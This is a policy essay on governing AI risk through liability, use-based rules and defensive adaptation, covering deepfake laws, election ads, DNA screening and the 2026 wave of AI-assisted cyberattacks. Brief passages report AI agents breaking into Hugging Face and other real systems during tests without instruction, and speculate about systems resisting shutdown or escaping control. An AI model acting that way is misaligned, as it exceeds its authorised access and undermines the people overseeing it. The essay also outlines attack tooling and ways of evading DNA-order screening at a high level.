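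For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, or $100 million in expected harm, and the same danger has a 5 per cent chance of causing a near miss that does $10 million in damage. To make the company face the full risk in advance, the court would have to add $2 billion to the compensation for a near miss, because a 5 per cent chance of paying $2 billion would cost the company $100 million on average.

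The $2 billion in the example is 200 times the damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so a court could not simply adopt the formula. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's short summary of the proposal, acknowledges that current law greatly limits punitive damages and requires provable negligence, and the proposal would change both rules. The award would also bankrupt a small host, so Weil would require insurance as well. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

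Nobody knows the probabilities in the example, and a court would have to estimate them after hearing experts who disagree. Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this, and wants the size of an award to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. A company that limited what its agents could do in order to prevent small, embarrassing break-ins would reduce both risks, while a company that only got better at hiding the break-ins would reduce neither.

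In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also accepts that liability has trouble with catastrophes that give no warning, because no earlier case exists in which to award damages. Liability cannot easily make a lab pay for provoking a race either. If one lab's advance led its rivals to hurry and take less care, a court could hardly hold that lab liable for harm its rivals later caused.

Researchers disagree about how far AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators set proper rules. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, the risk that frontier AI poses to people outside the company. Weil's case is fairly strong for companies that run their own models and have plenty to lose. For models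 with published weights, the gap-filling view seems closer to the truth, because a victim with nobody to sue cannot collect damages, however they are calculated.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

Truth on the Market points out that a company selling access to a model can see, long before a regulator could, how customers open accounts and pay, whether they hide behind proxies, and what patterns their requests follow. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require hosts, developers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

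Specific duties would also make lawsuits easier to win. Without them, the patient has to persuade a court that a reasonable host would have checked large customers or looked for signs of an attack. If a safety law required those checks and the host skipped them, the patient could point to the breach. Under the EU directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage suffered. The AI LEAD Act would go further and treat such a product as defective for the risks the rule was meant to reduce.

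Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that heavier liability might also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for harm done through a customer's product may prefer to sell that product itself. Skilled attackers can still operate without a commercial host, so these duties would mainly reduce harm by careless businesses and ordinary criminals.

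### Whether publishers of open weights should be protected

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, or conditional exemption, from antitrust law for American labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The labs want an exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The institute hopes its proposal would draw developers away from Chinese models, which they choose partly because American releases are irregular.

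This safe harbour would protect labs from antitrust claims but not from claims by people their models injure, so in principle Congress could grant it and still hold the same labs liable for harm. In practice, a lab that might have to pay for any harm strangers caused with its models would hesitate to promise regular releases, and would probably ask for protection from injury claims as well.

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi opposes giving developers immunity just because their models are open. Choi compares this immunity to a since-abandoned doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. A charity that injures someone has to pay even if it was trying to do good, and by the same reasoning a lab should not escape liability just because it gave its model away.

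Opponents of liability can point to the benefits of open weights for researchers and defenders. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A lab that publishes weights earns little from the hospitals, researchers and small companies that use them. If it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold models that would do more good than harm.

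That is a good argument against strict liability for every misuse of published weights, but it does not justify immunity. A court can still ask whether a lab tested its model for dangerous skills before publishing, and whether the model made an attack much easier than existing models would have. A lab that published a model no better at hacking than its predecessors would have a strong defence, unlike one that skipped the tests or ignored an alarming result.

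The EU's exemption instead depends on whether the supply was commercial. This protects volunteers who could never pay a large award, but it could also protect a non-profit group that carelessly published a dangerous biological model. Congress or the EU could exempt small non-commercial research projects and still require anyone who publishes a model above an agreed danger level to test it first. Such a rule would constrain American and European labs much more than Chinese ones.

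## Demanding rules on uses

A use-based rule applies to what someone does with AI, whichever model they use, while limits on training compute and bans on publishing weights apply to models. A law against rejecting job applicants because of their race is a use-based rule, and it applies whether an employer uses a closed model, a downloaded one or a spreadsheet. Such a law does not go out of date as training gets cheaper. The spread of AI capabilities can still weaken it, because more people can break it and fewer of them need a company's service to do so.

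Victims can sometimes sue for damages as well, but use-based rules mostly rely on public authorities, which enforce them through orders, fines and prosecution.

### Four tests of enforceability

Authorities can enforce a rule of this kind only if four conditions hold. They must be able to identify the user. The act must leave evidence that lets someone notice and prove it. A court must have jurisdiction over the user. And punishment after the fact must be adequate, either because it can repair the harm or because the threat of it deters nearly everyone.

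| Use | Identifiable user | Trace | Jurisdiction | Punishment afterwards is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring or credit decision by a registered company | Yes | Yes, if the company has to keep records | Yes | Mostly |
| Sexual images made without consent | Sometimes | Yes, once someone shares them | Often not | Only partly |
| Undisclosed AI-made political advertising | Usually | The ad is public, but the use of AI can be hard to prove | Yes, for domestic campaigns | Not if the election is over |
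| Help with a biological weapon | Often not | Perhaps none before the attack | Uncertain | No |

The answers partly depend on how the user got the model. Police have arrested several people accused of using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of children. In some cases the police acted on reports from the social network X, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn on the technology blog Techdirt. X could report these people because they used a hosted service, but nobody can report someone who makes the same images at home with a downloaded model.

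### Hiring and credit decisions

A bank that turns down a loan is named on the refusal, and it has an address, assets and a licence it wants to keep. If the decision was unlawful, the bank can reconsider the application and pay compensation, and a fine gives other banks a reason to check their own systems. This is true whether the bank's model was closed or open.

The trace is the weakest point, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how others fared, and discrimination may show up only across thousands of decisions. Regulators deal with this by making companies document their systems. The EU's AI Act does so for "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, judging whether people are creditworthy. Companies may use AI for these purposes if they meet certain duties. The Act bans other uses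 outright, including some manipulative, exploitative and surveillance practices, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act |
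| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

The duties for hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Nobody can say yet how well companies comply, and until the end of 2027 older laws on discrimination and data protection have to cover these uses. Hiring tools already on the market by then will be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

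Sixteen months is a long delay, but it weakens a rule on uses less than it would a rule on models. If catch-up progress is 20, a compute threshold can stop covering the models it was meant to cover within nine months. But a rule on using AI in hiring will suit the tools of 2027 as well as it would have suited those of 2024.

### Sexual images made without consent

The person who makes a fake sexual image of someone may be anonymous or abroad. The image is easy to recognise once it circulates, but by then strangers may have saved it, and convicting the maker cannot remove those copies.

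The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images. It also places duties on covered platforms, which are much easier to find than whoever published the image. Platforms must give people a way to report intimate images shared without their consent, including deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people). They have 48 hours after a report to remove the image and its copies, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints advice from the Federal Trade Commission. The victim doesn't have to know who made the image or with which model. If the platform fails to act, the victim can complain to the commission, which sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026.

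This is a sensible way to strengthen a weak rule, because a large platform is identifiable, within a court's reach and able to pay a fine. It does less about images that people share privately or post on sites outside American reach, and an image can spread widely in 48 hours.

The EU's new ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers the AI systems that make such images. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had supported it, arguing that existing rules mainly covered how the images spread on platforms. Companies may no longer put an AI system meant to make such images on the EU market. The ban also covers a general image generator if anyone could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it "without requiring significant technical modification" and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Organisations that use an AI system break the law only if they use it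 to make such images.

Two gaps remain. The AI Act's definition of a user (a "deployer") leaves out people acting in a private, non-professional capacity, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. The words "significant technical modification" will also be hard to apply to open-weight models. A skilled person can remove a model's safeguards with little effort, and others can then download the modified model and use it without changing it further. Courts will have to decide whether the original developer should have prevented that.

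Minnesota has also banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick, who thinks people should avoid these apps, still calls the law badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional. In the United States, a law that punishes a harmful act is easier to defend in court than one that bans a tool that also has lawful uses.

### Undisclosed AI in political advertising

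The United States has no federal rule requiring campaigns to say when an advertisement uses AI. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 require disclosure, so a fabricated video can still circulate if it is labeled. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a label. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that courts struck down similar laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds.

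The 2026 midterm elections gave the first substantial evidence of how campaigns behave. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks election advertising, found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to 11 October. More than 70 per cent did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Many of the campaigns in that figure had no legal duty to disclose their use of AI, so it does not measure the share that broke the law. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) describes two states without such a duty. Many state laws apply only during a set period near an election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The count also includes videos that used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a handshake, which a law on deepfakes may not cover.

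The true share of AI ads without a label may be even higher than 70 per cent, because labelled ads were the easiest for the researchers to find. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), they followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and looked for signs of AI in the footage. In that earlier count of 164 ads, unlabelled ads made up 69 per cent of the total but 78 per cent of the spending.

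New York does require disclosure, and a dispute there illustrates enforcement when the sponsor is known. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. Goldin (2026) reports in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that small text named Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor but did not mention AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August. The sponsor was easy to identify, and New York's authorities clearly have jurisdiction over a candidate for governor.

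The remedy is the hard part, because voters saw the ad before anyone could rule on it, and a fine after election day does not change the result. The 220 videos cost an average of about $620,000 each, so a modest fine would add little to the budget. Some states let the targeted candidate go to court, which helps only if the court acts within days. Oregon's disclosure law took effect before the 2024 election but was first tested only this year, according to OPB (2026), and officials then had to decide whether it required a label at all.

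Labels may not achieve much even when campaigns use them, because a disclosure rule can make campaigns more honest about their methods without making their ads more truthful. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise that an ad was made with AI may still absorb its false claims.

### Help with a biological weapon

Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in most countries, so a rule against using AI to help would add little. The user may work alone with a downloaded model, in which case no company has a record of the questions. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution replies to Chan that laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes traditional arms control easier. Investigators might learn of the project only when people fall ill. By then the maker might be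 dead or in a country that will not extradite them. No sentence is adequate punishment for a pandemic or likely to deter someone who expects to die in it.

This last test is decisive because the other three can sometimes be passed. A developer that hosts its own model may notice suspicious questions and tell the police, who can then charge the user with attempting or conspiring to make a weapon. Chan suggests that the United States and China share information about people who try to misuse models. Suppliers who screen orders for synthetic DNA may also catch some of these people. But these measures have to succeed nearly every time.

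Suppose a law stops each would-be offender with probability c, and n people would otherwise act. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − cⁿ

If each of 100 actors independently has a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that at least one does not is about 63 per cent. A lending law that 99 per cent of banks obeyed would be a great success, because each bank that complies protects its own customers. But with a weapon that could start a pandemic, one offender out of a hundred can do nearly all the harm the law was meant to prevent.

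### The case for rules by sector

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model because AI has no input that anyone can withhold. They want governments to rely instead on the bodies that already regulate each field, updated for AI. In AI Frontiers, they point out that institutions and laws already cover almost every area where someone might apply AI, from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing. Their regulatory models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They argue that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical work.

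The case for rules on uses is persuasive in lending, hiring, medicine and transport. A banking regulator knows what an unlawful loan refusal looks like and can already demand a bank's files, while a new AI agency would have to learn both the law and the business. Rules on uses also don't require an agreement with China or an estimate of how many months a capability will stay exclusive.

However, some of their examples support stronger measures than rules on use. The Food and Drug Administration generally requires companies to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it. Applying this approach to AI would mean testing dangerous systems before release, which is a restriction on models rather than on their uses.

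Horowitz and Kahn are also unsure whether AI helps unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They compare AI to a larger supply of physics PhDs, which governments do not regulate as they do weapons. The comparison is weak because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, whereas anyone who downloads a model can use its capabilities the same day.

Sector rules also do little when an AI system does something its user never intended. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, no customer had asked them to, so a ban on hacking with AI would have had no willing offender to deter. Similarly, the EU's image ban does not apply to an organisation whose system makes a prohibited image by accident. Lawmakers could hold whoever runs an agent responsible for what it does, which would encourage better supervision but would be of little use if the people in charge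 could no longer stop the system.

### What a campaign gives up

A campaign against discrimination or fake intimate images loses fairly little by asking only for rules on how AI is used. It can probably win these rules sooner than a limit on models, and they will still apply after the next open-weight release.

By demanding only rules on uses, campaigners who worry about engineered pandemics or loss of control would give up most of what they want. They would have no say over which systems companies build, and no way to hold a model back during the months when only its developer has the weights. Once somebody published those weights, a later government could no longer hold the model back. The EU made this concession in the preamble to its image ban, which says that the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical capability to make such images.

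## Demanding defences before a capability spreads

A hospital with updated software and working backups is harder to harm, whichever model an attacker uses and wherever the attacker lives. Demanding defences therefore doesn't require control over models or the people who have them, but defenders need time to learn what capability is coming and finish preparing before attackers can use it.

Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when frontier models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when comparable models are widely available. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to catch up on cyberattack skills. Toner would put most of the effort into using those months to prepare defences, rather than trying to keep a fixed capability away from criminals indefinitely.

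### From forecast to recovery

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders can do once they assume a capability will spread. It breaks the path to harm into five steps: someone develops the capability, others get it, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models address the first two steps, while adaptation addresses the later ones by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying its effects.

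For a cyberattack on a power grid, avoidance could mean international agreements that make it easier to prosecute attackers. Defence could mean using AI to find and repair flaws in the grid's software. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and practice in restarting the grid.

These measures multiply, because

expected damage = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, a tenth succeed, and each success does $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Halving one of the three numbers would only reduce it to $50 million, but halving all three would reduce it to $12.5 million.

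Preparing defences starts with a forecast, and forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI's hacking skills improve. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. A planner preparing for a fourfold increase in task length would have allowed 16 months under the November estimate and a little over nine under the February one.

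Testers then have to notice when the capability appears. Toner supports trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, since these can reveal a danger before anyone exploits it. Defenders also need early access to the model to find out what it would do to their own systems. They can then fix the weaknesses they can and prepare to recover from attacks on the rest.

### Project Glasswing and the time it takes to install a fix

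Anthropic tried this approach in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected defenders, including large technology companies and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. Starting with such software is efficient because one repair to an operating system can protect millions of users.

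About five months later, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete software exploits. Five months is enough to find many flaws, but each fix must then be installed on the affected computers. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once a fix was available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 per cent were still unrepaired after a year.

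Suppose a Glasswing partner found a flaw one month into the buffer and the software's maker took the customary 90 days to release a fix. Only a month of the buffer would remain, and fewer than half of the affected systems would have the fix when it ended. If the maker took 30 days, more than half would have it. Releasing the fix 60 days sooner would help users as much as delaying the release of open weights by two months.

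Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models can turn published fixes into working attacks. An organisation that is slow to install a fix can therefore be in danger from the day the fix comes out.

Some people hope that defenders can stay ahead by always using better models than attackers have. Toner thinks this will partly work in some cases. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more pessimistic about the near future. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. That is plausible, because an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computers, while a hospital can't risk a crash when an agent repairs its network.

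### The attacks of autumn 2026

The months after Glasswing began provide a partial test of the adaptation buffer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Selected defenders get Mythos Preview |
| June | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns that AI could transform cyber operations within months |
| August | Attackers are using Artex, an AI hacking tool, by this month at the latest |
| About the end of August | Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights ends |
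| 22 September | Software makers have issued fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks yet visible |
| First half of October | Reports of data breaches in Japan surge |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September |
| 5 December | The FBI warns of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide |

The clearest numbers come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September and 830 between 1 and 16 October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 to about 52. These figures exclude financial and telecoms firms. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the attacks to AI tools, but the totals cover breaches of every kind, so they don't show how much of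 the rise AI caused.

Artex is an open-source program that directs a language model through an attack, from finding targets to stealing data. In an alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI says that Artex lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once, and that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. One set of attacks, on South Korean financial institutions, exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Artex's developer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 exposed Artex control panels.

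The FBI's December warning also covered government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure that involved automated AI tools.

Attackers were using Artex before GLM-5.3's weights were due out, so the timing doesn't show that the model's availability caused the rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the low cost of the attacks to freely available hacking tools combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other companies' models. Keeping weights closed doesn't completely protect a buffer if criminals can buy access from a reseller.

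The NCSC also found that attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness. An AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that a human attacker might have missed for years. The NCSC thinks established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It had already forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

This complicates the case for adaptation buffers. Glasswing targeted undiscovered flaws in important software, while the autumn attackers mostly got in through old weaknesses that the victims had had years to close. Another three months would probably have made little difference to those organisations. They needed staff and money, or a regulator that forced them to act. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

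Glasswing may still have prevented greater harm. Nobody can count the attacks that failed because a software maker had already repaired the flaw, so the autumn figures can't show that the programme failed. They do suggest that giving the best model to large software companies won't protect a small clinic that never installs the repairs.

### Biology: screening DNA orders

Defenders against biological weapons can still control a physical input. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the corresponding DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. A careful company compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and has an expert review suspicious matches. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms, because it makes the dangerous use harder to carry out.

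Cheaper AI training doesn't weaken the screening of DNA orders. A model may explain how to assemble a virus, but the user still needs the DNA. Screening also helps against people who learned the method from a textbook. It would be less effective if DNA became as easy to make as text is to copy. Biosecurity specialists worry about benchtop synthesis machines for this reason, since a laboratory that owns one may not have to order DNA from a company.

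American rules on screening have had little legal force. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a framework under which researchers with federal funding were to buy only from companies that screen. It did not cover buyers without federal money. After revoking the order, President Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require the companies themselves to screen.

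Voluntary screening has serious gaps. Researchers at MIT used simple tricks to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled them. A buyer can also split an order among several companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence. Software that checks for known sequences may miss an altered one that still works. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins to get past several screening programs, though software updates then closed most of that gap.

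A useful law would therefore cover every seller and every maker of benchtop machines, require tests with disguised orders, and let companies compare suspicious purchases. Other countries would also need similar laws, because a determined buyer can look for a supplier in a country without one.

Other biological defences take longer to build. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines or antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which is longer than most measured lags. A government can buy masks within a typical buffer, but it would have to start work on vaccines years earlier.

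The buffer may already be over for AI that can help novices create known pathogens. Toner wrote in 2025 that there was already a clear forecast of such models, so work on defences should begin. If open-weight models have caught up in biology about as quickly as in other subjects, that ability is now freely available.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject nonproliferation and argue for resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on one barrier. If someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails all at once, and a society that relied on it has few other defences.

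They also argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. An attacker may ask for a persuasive email, and whether it is used for marketing or fraud depends only on the attacker's other software. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work where the fraud happens, and they also work against fraudulent emails written by people.

A later essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, defends this view with the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have long outperformed unaided people and have been free to download. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The early internet worms did great damage before defences caught up, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers.

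Events in autumn 2026 support part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that hospitals, schools and small public agencies were badly defended, and had called Glasswing important but insufficient. But Artex does not fit the history they describe well. The NCSC says tools like Artex were made to help organisations test their own defences, and criminals adopted them anyway. The older programs found flaws and left a skilled person to exploit them, whereas Artex can carry out much of the attack.

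Narayanan and Kapoor accept that resilience is politically difficult because it requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because a president can do it alone, and it feels fair to put the burden on those who create the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments that neglect resilience to end up with harsher restrictions that work less well.

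Their dispute with supporters of restrictions is narrower than it looks. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limited access might help in the short run. They object more strongly to restrictions that must keep expanding to hold back the same capability. Toner shares this objection but also sees value in a short delay.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

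For some dangers, no amount of preparation may be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where physicists discovered an easy way to release nuclear energy, using materials as common as glass, metal and a battery. Millions of people could then destroy a city, and a few of them would want to. No city could protect itself. Bostrom thinks that avoiding devastation in such a world would take extremely effective policing, probably with constant surveillance, and much stronger global governance.

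The "easy nukes" thought experiment shows that resilience rests on an unstated assumption that defenders can block most attacks or survive those they miss, though it doesn't show that any AI capability is like easy nukes. The assumption largely holds for software, because people can repair flaws and restore data from backups. An engineered pandemic comes closer to Bostrom's case, since one release could spread worldwide before a vaccine existed. But the attacker would still need DNA, equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives defenders a chance to intervene.

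If AI did produce something like an easy nuke, a five-month buffer would help little. The only helpful demands would be that developers not build the model or not publish it. This possibility is a good reason to test for such capabilities before release, but a weak one for restricting every model that helps with hacking or biology, because there are defences against most of those abilities.

### When the buffer is too short

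Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail, because the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard. Several dangerous capabilities might arrive within a few years, alongside economic upheaval and international conflict. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There might then be no buffer at all, since nobody would have to wait for a new model.

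Toner also excludes AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience adapting to tools that criminals misuse, but they have never faced machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, and expect stronger infrastructure and better computer security to also protect against AI systems that act on their own.

They have some evidence for this. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Better basic security would have stopped some of them. But a much more capable system could look for weaknesses that defenders don't know about, and it might resist being shut down. Ordinary defences are worth having against today's agents, but they don't replace limits on the most advanced systems.

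### Lengthening the buffer or using it

A campaign can ask for more time or for better use of the time available, and Toner supports both. She would lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread, or by forecasting it sooner so that preparation starts earlier.

| Demand | Effect | Who has to act | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before publishing the weights of a dangerous model | Ends the buffer later | Every developer close to the frontier, including those in China | Until the waiting period ends |
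| Report a dangerous capability before releasing the model | Starts the buffer earlier | Developers and government testers | For that capability only |
| Give hospitals, utilities and their suppliers early access | Uses the buffer to find flaws | Developers | As long as the repaired software stays in use |
| Fund security updates and set deadlines for installing them | Uses the buffer to close known weaknesses | Legislators and regulators | As long as the funding and checks continue |
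| Require all DNA suppliers to screen orders | Makes weapons harder to build | Legislators in many countries | While most users still buy DNA from suppliers |
| Maintain backups and protective equipment | Limits the damage from attacks that succeed | Governments and individual organisations | For years, with upkeep |

Demands to lengthen a buffer are usually simpler to state and check, because they concern few developers. But campaigners have to win the delay again for each new capability, and one developer that refuses can end it for everyone. Defences need action by thousands of organisations, but they mostly remain useful when the next model comes out, and a country can build many of them without an agreement with its rivals.

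An organisation with no plan gains nothing from a delay, so campaigners who ask for a delay should also ask which organisations will use it, what they will have finished by the time it ends, and who will pay.

A new buffer period may have just begun. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI has built, which has no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open-weight models again take four to seven months to catch up, counting from that warning, they will match this ability between April and July 2027. A campaign could demand that, by April, hospitals and utilities close their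 known weaknesses and show that they can restore their systems from backups.
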